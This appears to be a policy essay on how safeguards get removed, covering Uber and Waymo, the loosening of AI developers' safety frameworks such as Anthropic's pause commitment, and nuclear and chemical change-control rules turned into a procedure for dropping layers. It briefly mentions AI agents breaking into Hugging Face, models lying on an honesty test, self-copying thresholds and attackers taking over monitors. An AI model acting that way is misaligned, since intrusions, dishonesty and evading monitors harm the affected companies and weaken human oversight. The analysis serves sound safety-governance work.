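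Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, that many trips without a pedestrian death would be compatible with a rate of one death per 17,000 trips. Some of those trips were presumably made with two operators, so the record is weaker evidence about the safety of using one operator.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed nine months later. By then it had solved the technical problems that had kept Volvo's systems off by changing the frequency of its own radars and working with Volvo to decide which system's braking command would take priority. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor.

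Uber also reported that ending the braking delay had not increased false alarms. It got that result in much easier conditions, after cutting its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph and limiting its cars to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. Uber had returned to a much earlier stage of rollout, with two people in every car. Removing people from self-driving cars can be justified, and Waymo later removed its human drivers altogether.

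## The written commitments that require the layers

Companies made most of the removals described so far one safeguard at a time. In a safety framework, a developer tries to settle some of these decisions in advance by publishing rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs before training, use or release can continue. Several leading developers with such frameworks have since loosened the rules that would have required them to stop.

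### How a rule protects a stack

In the four-layer example, successful attempts rose from 10 a year to 20, then 100, then 1,000 as the company removed layers. If its framework had capped the total at 20, the company could still have dropped its rate limits, but not human review. A cap applies to the whole stack, so it limits the combined risk that separate tests of each layer miss.

Suppose the company replaces the cap with a promise to keep risk "reasonable." All four layers still work and 10 attempts a year still succeed, so a leave-one-out test of the rule would put its value at zero. The new wording makes a difference only later, when somebody proposes removing a layer and the old wording would have forbidden it.

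A rule can also lead a company to build layers. Holden Karnofsky helped invent this kind of framework in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he credits the original policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses. Researchers prioritized the company's classifiers largely because the policy required robustness. Running the classifiers then took work from many departments, which had to handle complaints about false alarms, judge exemption requests and get partner companies to use the same filters. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, but he doubts it would have happened without a written goal.

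A framework blocks no attack by itself, however, and the company that wrote it can rewrite it.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

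That commitment remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which explicitly required defense in depth for dangerous models. If the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model, or delete the model's weights if it could not secure them. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Anthropic expected to need the strongest of these steps only rarely.

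Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, changed much of this.

| Issue | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards not ready | Equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model or pause training | Delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Anthropic cannot show that a model is below a danger threshold | Treat the model as above it | Assess the risk and explain why the benefits justify it |
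| Safeguards for future models | Required standards for each threshold | Company goals, plus recommendations for the whole industry |
| Current protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required for models above the threshold | Maintain or improve them |
| Public reporting | Key materials on evaluations and deployment | A Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

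Anthropic must delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Neither duty applies if even one competitor is moving ahead carelessly.

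Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, uncertainty about a model's danger triggered stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 instead releases Anthropic from the duty to delay when it is uncertain about competitors, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The new version kept every safeguard in use. It commits Anthropic to keeping classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and to reporting noteworthy changes in the protections that its Risk Reports describe. The commitments it dropped were for safeguards that more dangerous models will need and that nobody has built yet.

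### The case for version 3.0

Anthropic's official reason is that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Firstpost reported that a company statement cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

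Karnofsky puts more weight on flaws in the old design. The policy had worked while its next goal was within reach. The levels after that seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought models might reach those levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing, possibly for years. Staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

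Karnofsky also thought the policy distorted judgment. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have been commercially ruinous, which created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. The remark appears in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but he expected the pressure to grow.

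He also doesn't think a lone pause would have persuaded anyone. Anthropic turned on its stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. In his view, a company that stopped work during such a period would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

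Critics reply that people had relied on the old wording. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Another argued that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust the required safeguards over time, not to abandon the structure of "if a model can do this, we will do that or stop." Karnofsky answered that he had always expected large changes and had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

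The record supports parts of both positions. Anthropic always kept the right to revise its policy. The original proposal for such frameworks, which Karnofsky developed with the evaluation group METR, also included an escape clause for cases where less careful developers continued their work. But a company using that clause was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic rewrote its policy before it reached that point, and so avoided having to make the announcement. In Version 3.0, it kept a milder form of this requirement, promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms.

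Karnofsky's point about pressure is persuasive, because people measure badly when one answer would ruin them. One remedy is to make the answer matter less. Another is to have someone else do the measuring, and version 3.0 moves toward this by requiring outside review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the public version. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company.

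### Smaller revisions in both directions

The policy's other revisions show how a framework changes in ordinary times. In the change log on its website, Anthropic (2026) records in the October 2024 entry that it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, saying this would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and judged that its lapses had posed minimal risk. The same revision downgraded one danger threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a checkpoint for further testing, because Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level it first considered, did not call for stronger safeguards. The revision also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

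Anthropic narrowed its stronger security standard in May 2025, the month the company first had to meet it. The earlier text did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that handle model weights. Karnofsky later wrote that stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. NASA had similarly adjusted its standard for O-ring damage to fit what its boosters could do, but Anthropic published its change, so outsiders could object.

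Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of danger thresholds. A revision that May is harder to classify, because a model must be more capable to cross the new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but the harm can be smaller. The old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers models that can substitute for the scarce specialists such teams would otherwise need to cause damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

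Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy's rules do not cover. But while Anthropic promised the unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance in version 3.0, in version 3.4 it promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the others a minimally redacted copy.

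Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. CEO Dario Amodei said the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had stopped general releases of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

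These steps are good evidence that a company can drop a promise to pause and still pause. Version 2.2 would also have required a halt, with unfinished security as one of the grounds, but Anthropic's leaders now choose when to stop and resume. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable" while arguing for a slower pace, and hopes to formalize the company's voluntary steps over time. Version 3.4, which was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2, did not include the 14-day wait.

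The goals that replaced some of the old requirements have also produced results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. It met the goal in October, almost three months early. But this is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result, and it was only moderately confident of success at the start.

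### Competitor clauses at other companies

OpenAI had made its rules depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 revision added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk because it planned to handle persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations.

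Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing development or deployment, or adding further checks, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, from the same month, called for stopping development of a model that reached its "critical" risk level. Meta has since weakened its commitment to pause as well, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

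The reasoning behind competitor clauses resembles the leave-one-out test, but here the first removal does the damage and the second adds none. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, and they can all find out which model is easier to misuse. If both companies have the full four-layer stack, 10 attempts succeed. If the first company cuts back to refusal training alone, every attacker goes there and 1,000 succeed. If the second company then does the same, the total is still 1,000.

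The first of these two companies to remove its layers does all the damage, whereas within one company's stack the last removal does the most. The second company's removal appears to add no damage, so that company could truthfully report that its change did not increase overall risk, which was one of OpenAI's conditions. The damage is also harder to repair, because neither company would see any improvement from restoring its own layers alone.

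The example is exaggerated. Many attackers don't compare models before choosing one, and a company with a clearly better model still protects people by guarding it. Competitor clauses also make little sense for accidents inside a company. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the harm didn't depend on what rivals were doing. Anthropic's version 3.0 partly checks this kind of reasoning. If the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, rather than only the CEO and the officer responsible for the policy.

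### Disputes over whether a rule applied

A company can also keep a rule but decide that it does not cover a particular case. Gallagher describes three such disputes, and the companies' explanations below come from her account.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the company's first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project believes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI announced the safeguards associated with that level, but acknowledged further on that they might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it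 had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording clear.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it makes a safeguard depend on something the company cannot measure well, so someone must decide what to do when the answer is unknown. The rule for such cases in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

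The second dispute concerns Google, which released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 on February 12, 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance." A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had also run further safety tests. A week afterwards, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had been running on a new model, which is plausible but unproven. A higher score on puzzles doesn't show that a model is more dangerous, but new evaluations are meant to check whether it is.

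xAI's commitment is the clearest case because it set a numerical limit. In August 2025 the company published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher counters that the danger of losing control may be greater with such models because they act on their own. xAI could easily have restricted the limit to chatbots in the framework, but it made the distinction only after a model had failed.

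A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score by about three percentage points in either direction, so this score is weak evidence that the model meets the limit. A fixed limit makes violations easy to see, but it also lets a company aim for a score just below it.

In all three cases, the company that wanted to release the model also interpreted the rule. No outside body had the authority to settle the question before release.

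### The Future of Life Institute's index

The broadest comparison of these frameworks comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 index, published in July, assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

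The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some cited conditions involving competitors. The reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost." According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that all could verify.

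Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might well have given higher grades. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the documents and Anthropic says it changed its commitment.

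The index also records progress. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. Meta's describes threats in more detail and has added provisions on loss of control. Anthropic received a B- for its framework, the highest grade in that category, even though it had dropped its pause commitment a few months earlier.

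Longer documents can still leave the important decisions open. The institute criticized the frameworks for sometimes lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises on safety. The institute found no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which is consistent with the dispute over Grok Code Fast 1. Gallagher also notes that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner framework to comply with California's AI safety law, leaving its detailed policy voluntary.

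### Stated reasons for removing safeguards

If companies remove layers mainly because each one looks redundant, they should often give redundancy as their reason. The table sorts the main removals described so far by the company's stated reason, or its main one if it gave several. Operating safeguards are those that act on a model or its users, or check a product before release. Redundancy means the company thought other safeguards or tests would do the job. The table includes the three disputed cases, although the companies deny breaking their rules.

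| Main stated reason | Operating safeguards | Written commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 6: GPT-3 waitlist; DALL-E 2 waitlist; longer testing at OpenAI; Meta's human risk reviews; expert testers' doubts about GPT-4o; Uber's second operator | 2: OpenAI's tracking of persuasion; new evaluations for Deep Think |
| Cost | 1: Anthropic's first classifiers, replaced by cheaper ones | 1: Anthropic's three-month testing interval |
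| Usability | 5: Claude Code approvals; Fable 5's broad biology classifier; ChatGPT's mental health restrictions; Bing's conversation caps; Uber's emergency braking | 0 |
| Competition | 0 | 3: unconditional commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Changed evidence | 1: GPT-2's staged release | 1: Anthropic's self-copying threshold |
| Other, unclear or disputed | 3: safeguards in OpenAI's ExploitGym runs; safeguards in the UK institute's test of Mythos 5; Volvo's braking in Uber's cars | 7: Meta's pause pledge; Anthropic's protection against insiders, nuclear and radiological thresholds, and staff access to full reports; ChatGPT's self-harm refusals; safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex; xAI's honesty limit |

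Redundancy was the main stated reason for changing six of the 16 operating safeguards, slightly more than usability, but only two of the 14 written commitments. When companies gave a clear reason for changing a commitment, the most common was competition. It accounts for three of the four weakened pause pledges, which are the most important changes in the table. The idea that safeguards disappear because they look redundant therefore fits products much better than frameworks. Anthropic's argument was that it would give up too much and achieve too little by pausing alone, not that its other safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

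Companies choose which reasons to state, though. OpenAI's shorter testing could be classed under competition, for example, since people familiar with the process gave that as the cause. A complaint about usability is often also a commercial concern, since annoyed customers may leave. These cases are also the ones that became public, and a different sample could change the order.

Redundancy may matter more than the count suggests because it can make a removal acceptable even when it isn't the motive. OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT's restrictions to please users, but justified the timing by pointing to new protective tools. Anthropic replaced approval prompts that tired people out, and it had a classifier ready to take over. In both cases, confidence in another layer helped the company decide to remove a safeguard it already wanted to remove.

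The same companies also added or tightened commitments.

| Apparent reason | Commitments added or tightened |
|---|---|
| More capable models | 4: Anthropic's thresholds for AI research and for helping state weapons programs; its reports on the risk of sabotage by its models; its 14-day wait |
| An incident | 2: OpenAI's rules on monitoring agents and on pausing work after a serious alert |
| To replace or balance a weaker commitment | 3: Anthropic's Risk Reports, public safety goals and outside reviews |
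| Outside pledges or legal deadlines | 3: xAI's honesty limit; wider coverage at Google DeepMind; wider coverage at Meta |
| Unclear | 1: the trust's powers over Anthropic's outside reviews |

The revisions contain 13 additions and 14 losses, though these totals depend on how finely one divides each revision. Most of the additions require a company to measure, watch or report something, while the most serious losses concern the duty to stop. The main exceptions among the additions are OpenAI's rule on alerts and Anthropic's 14-day wait, which can halt work, but only in part of a company and usually for a short time.

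Barkett and colleagues had proposed using such revisions to test whether AI companies are learning or normalizing deviance. The results are mixed. The new thresholds and monitoring rules mostly followed stronger models or an incident, as expected if companies were learning. But the pause pledges became more permissive, and the companies that explained the change cited their competitors, which fits normalization.

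## How to decide whether a layer can go

Some safeguards should be removed, because a developer that never dropped one would end up with a slow, expensive product that refuses too much. But it is hard to tell a redundant layer from one that only looks redundant because the others are working. Operators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors face the same problem, and their regulators have written detailed rules for it.

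### The case for removal

Classifiers use computing power, reviewers need salaries, and rate limits annoy customers. Blocking legitimate work can also make people less safe, as when a model's safeguards stopped Hugging Face's staff from analyzing an attack on the company's systems.

Extra layers also make a system harder to understand. Marais and Leveson argue that redundancy adds complexity, and that complex systems are harder to test, maintain and predict.

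The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that redundancy can make things worse. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) with three reasons why more guards might produce less security.

The first is common-mode error, in which one fault defeats several protections or a new protection adds its own fault. If one guard in a thousand would help a thief, a force of 10 guards has a 1% chance of including one, and a force of 100 has a 9.5% chance. An AI monitor can create a similar risk because it needs access to much of what the model does, and an attacker who takes over the monitor gets that access too.

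The second is social shirking, in which people do less because they expect others to do the work. For example, a research team may leave a model's refusals weak because it expects the classifier to catch whatever gets through.

Sagan called the third overcompensation, which means taking more risk because you feel protected. A company that trusts its monitor might let an agent handle payments or run overnight. If the monitor halves the chance of harm in each risky task but the company assigns three times as many of them, expected harm rises by half.

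In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simplified security system as its operators added guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that an effect is possible under certain assumptions, but not how often it occurs in real organizations.

Keeping every layer is not necessarily the cautious choice, but these arguments do not show that fewer layers are generally safer, since a developer can often fix a bad layer instead of dropping it. Marais and Leveson also report an argument for variety from René Amalberti, who studied very safe systems. He held that tuning any set of safety measures improves safety only up to a limit, and that further progress requires new kinds of measures. A company that drops a mediocre layer to perfect a good one may therefore lose more safety than it gains.

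### Waymo's removal of human drivers

For years, Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, had trained employees sit behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. Waymo then removed this major safeguard and published evidence about the result. It began running some cars without these employees in a suburb of Phoenix in 2017, opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020, and then expanded city by city.

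Waymo measured what its drivers contributed by simulating what the car would have done if they had not taken over. In 2020 it published results from 6.1 million miles with drivers and 65,000 without. Of the 47 collisions and other contacts it counted, 18 actually happened and 29 occurred only in simulation, because a driver had stepped in. This is a leave-one-out test that puts nobody at risk. An AI developer could similarly record every harmful attempt that human reviewers stop and check whether any other layer would have stopped it.

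Waymo has since compared its driverless cars with human drivers, using 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company reported in 2025 that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than they would expect from people driving in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. By September 2025, Waymo had reached 127 million driverless miles and was reporting similar reductions.

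This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than ordinary driving where Waymo operates. The study did not compare driverless cars with Waymo cars that still had a driver, so it does not show that the backup drivers were redundant. The 29 simulated contacts suggest that the drivers were preventing some collisions. Waymo argues for removing the drivers on the grounds that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is often a better reason to remove a layer than redundancy.

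The figures have other limits. Waymo's own staff produced them and had to estimate the human crash rate, partly because people don't report every crash. The cars drove in mapped areas of a few mostly warm cities, and the 2025 study left out freeways. Deaths are even harder to compare. Americans have about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused fewer than two over 127 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 230 million miles without a death to rule out a rate as high as the human one. A good average can also hide a specific fault, such as the one that led Waymo to recall its software in December 2025 after cars had driven past stopped school buses.

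### Rules for changes at chemical plants

US chemical plants must follow a procedure called management of change. The federal rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, is available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Before changing a hazardous process, an employer must consider five things:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any changes it requires to operating procedures
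- how long it will last
- who has to authorize it

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the process restarts. Only a "replacement in kind" is exempt, such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. Few changes to an AI system would qualify, since a new version of a classifier will probably miss different attacks than the old one did.

Guidance attached to the rule covers changes to alarms, interlocks and computer programs. It suggests a checklist for minor changes and a full hazard evaluation for complex ones, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. According to the guidance, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless somebody sets and monitors a time limit.

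The rule covers any plant with at least 250 pounds of methyl isocyanate, far less than the tank at Bhopal held. Under such a rule, managers there would have had to review the plan to turn off the refrigeration. They would probably have noticed that the temperature alarm no longer suited a warm tank. But the rule doesn't limit how much risk a change can add, so they could have considered all five matters and still turned off the refrigeration.

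### Rules for changes at reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets reactor operators make many changes without prior approval. Its rule 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments* (eCFR), explicitly counts a removal as a change. Operators need approval first if a change meets any of the rule's eight criteria.

| What the change would do | Number of criteria |
|---|---|
| Cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction already analyzed | 4 |
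| Make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result | 2 |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material | 1 |
| Depart from the established method of safety analysis | 1 |

The operator must explain in writing why a change does not need approval and report its changes to the NRC at least every two years.

Two of these ideas would be useful at AI companies. One is to give new kinds of failure extra scrutiny, even if they seem unlikely. Ending human review would create a new kind of failure if an AI judge had been referring dangerous actions to people, as in Yang's tests. The other is to treat a change of evaluation method as a change in its own right. Otherwise a developer could relax its classifier and switch to an easier jailbreak test in the same month, and the results would show no decline.

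Operators must compare each change with the plant's safety analysis as updated for earlier changes. This prevents them from relying on old measurements, but it also makes each increase in risk part of the baseline for the next change. The rule's text sets no limit on the total of many minimal increases. If ten changes each raised risk by 10%, the final risk would be about 2.6 times the original.

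The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, deals with cumulative risk more directly. It covers changes that do need approval and that the operator supports with a risk calculation. Its main numerical limits are for the frequency of core damage, meaning severe damage to the reactor's fuel. The NRC will normally consider a change that adds less than one chance in a million per year. It will consider an increase of up to one in 100,000 only if the plant's total stays below about one in 10,000, and it normally won't consider a larger increase. The limits for a large early release of radiation are ten times stricter.

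Besides meeting these limits, the change must be consistent with defense in depth, keep sufficient safety margins and comply with existing regulations, and the operator must monitor its effects. The NRC requires a separate judgment on defense in depth because a risk calculation includes only the failures that analysts have thought of. Operators should keep the layers independent, varied and reasonably balanced, and should not rely too heavily on procedures and human action to make up for weaker equipment.

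The NRC acknowledges that it could have let operators eliminate every measure not needed for adequate protection. It chose a stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems kept appearing even in a mature industry. That reasoning applies at least as well to AI, which is newer and has worse risk estimates.

The guide also requires decision makers to track the cumulative effect of changes. If an operator proposes several changes at once, it must assess them separately and together. The operator can't offset a greater risk from common events with a smaller risk from rare ones. If it later changes part of an approved package, it must check whether the rest is still acceptable.

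The NRC is now considering looser rules for changes that operators make without prior approval. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, July 2026) describes a proposal that would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that a change increases risk only minimally. The NRC's chairman said the wider package would strip out "unnecessary conservatism." In June, the agency had already endorsed an alternative, risk-based way of evaluating changes (NRC, 2026).

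The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which reviews the NRC's work, broadly supported the proposal. According to ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the proposed limits would require each change to add less than one in two million to the yearly chance of core damage, and the total chance to stay below one in 10,000. A plant that started at one in 100,000 could make about 180 changes of nearly the maximum size before reaching the total limit, and core damage would then be ten times as likely. Operators would still have to maintain defense in depth, but the committee found little guidance on how to judge this themselves. It recommended that NRC staff audit early decisions closely.

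gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, reported on October 28 that the NRC had finalized its first major reactor rule under the executive order behind this overhaul. That rule concerned evidence from government demonstration projects, so the new limits were still only a proposal.

### A cumulative limit for the four-layer stack

Suppose the company with the four-layer stack decides that any change may add at most 50 successful attempts a year. The full stack lets 10 through. If managers judge every proposal against the full stack, dropping the rate limits adds 10 and dropping human review adds 40, so both pass. But dropping both raises the total from 10 to 100, an increase of 90.

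The company could instead judge each proposal against its current stack, or limit the total increase since the original stack.

| Rule | First proposal: drop rate limits | Second proposal: drop human review |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 added, compared with the original stack | Adds 10: allowed | Adds 40: allowed |
| At most 50 added, compared with the current stack | Adds 10: allowed | Adds 80: refused |
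| At most 50 added in total since the original stack | Total added 10: allowed | Total added 90: refused |

Comparing with the current stack works here because the second step is large, but it is less reliable against small steps. Suppose teams make a series of changes that each raise one layer's miss rate by half. The first six add 5, 7.5, 11, 17, 25 and 38 successful attempts a year, so each passes the test. By then 114 attempts succeed each year, more than if the company had dropped both rate limits and human review. A limit of 50 on the cumulative increase would stop the fifth change.

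A cumulative limit still lets the company drop either rate limits or human review, but not both. Its managers have to decide which removal is worth more, so a team that wants to drop a layer has a reason to care what other teams have dropped.

The limit should be a number of successful attempts, here 60 a year (the original 10 plus 50), not a miss rate. Growth in use can then push the total over the limit even if every miss rate stays the same.

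The starting point for the count must also stay fixed. If the company resets the count with each new model release, it can add another 50 successful attempts each time, much as NASA kept loosening its standard for O-ring damage.

### A removal procedure

A cumulative limit works only if somebody measures the total and can refuse a change. The industrial rules and the evidence from AI systems combine into a seven-step procedure.

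1. Write down why the layer exists and which earlier decisions relied on it. Regulatory Guide 1.174 tells operators to consider the original reason for each requirement. If the company ended human review because the classifier was good enough, a proposal to relax the classifier should reopen that decision.
2. Measure the current stack with and without the layer. Results from launch are not good enough, and neither are separate tests of each layer. If possible, leave the layer running but stop it from blocking anything, and send only test attacks through, so that the trial does not expose the public.
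3. Test attacks that the developers have not seen. If the classifier missed half of new attacks instead of a tenth, the full stack would let 50 attempts through, and dropping the rate limits would raise the total to 100. A removal that looked safe on familiar attacks would then break the limit.
4. Compare the total with the cumulative limit, then judge defense in depth separately. The second judgment should cover whether the remaining layers work in different ways and whether one fault could disable several of them.
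5. Give one person responsibility for the whole stack, with the authority to refuse a change by any team. That person should also answer for how much legitimate use the stack blocks. An owner who gets blame only for incidents has no reason to approve a removal.
6. Put an expiry date on every suspension. The layer should come back automatically on that date unless the owner approves an extension, so that forgetting about a suspension ends it.
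7. Decide before the removal what would bring the layer back, and keep the means to restore it. A company can turn a classifier back on in minutes, but if it has dismissed its reviewers, it may need months to hire and train new ones.

The measurements are manageable at the example's scale. After dropping the rate limits, the company should expect 10 successes in 5,000 test attempts. That result would put the true rate below 34 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, well within the limit of 60. If the company then dropped human review, about 50 of the 5,000 attempts would succeed. A rule that restores the layer just dropped whenever more than 30 attempts succeed would seldom lead to the wrong decision in either case.

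When Anthropic replaced approval prompts in Claude Code, it did the second step better than the third, because its comparison used clearly dangerous commands rather than the ambiguous actions that the classifier tends to miss.

A full review of every small change would be wasteful. Marais and Leveson warn that more detailed procedures can lead workers to comply blindly or lose motivation. The chemical industry uses a checklist for minor changes and a full review for major ones, which is sensible as long as the minor changes still count toward the total.

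### What transfers poorly to AI

Attackers respond to changes in safeguards, whereas a reactor pump doesn't become more likely to fail because its backup is gone. If attackers behave as before, ending human review adds 40 successful attempts a year, for a total of 50. If they learn that nobody is checking accounts and make twice as many attempts, 100 will succeed. Tests before a removal can't fully measure this response, so the company needs to keep testing afterwards.

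Miss rates for AI safeguards are also much less certain than failure rates for industrial equipment. Reactor operators have decades of records for similar parts, while a jailbreak that spreads online can change a classifier's miss rate overnight, and a new model can change every miss rate in the stack. A limit of one chance in a million would mean little when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. AI developers should use coarser limits with wider margins, and treat small measured differences as unknown rather than zero.

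How to set the limit is also unclear. The NRC derives its limits from a public goal that reactors should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks people face, but AI developers have no agreed equivalent. They can count successful jailbreaks, but they don't know how many would lead to serious harm, especially to catastrophes that have never happened. A company that sets its limit at 50 successful attempts therefore can't easily show that 50 is safe.

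Reactor operators must also report to a regulator that can inspect their reasoning. If an AI company adopted the same procedure without such a regulator, it would set the limit, run the tests and approve the exceptions itself.

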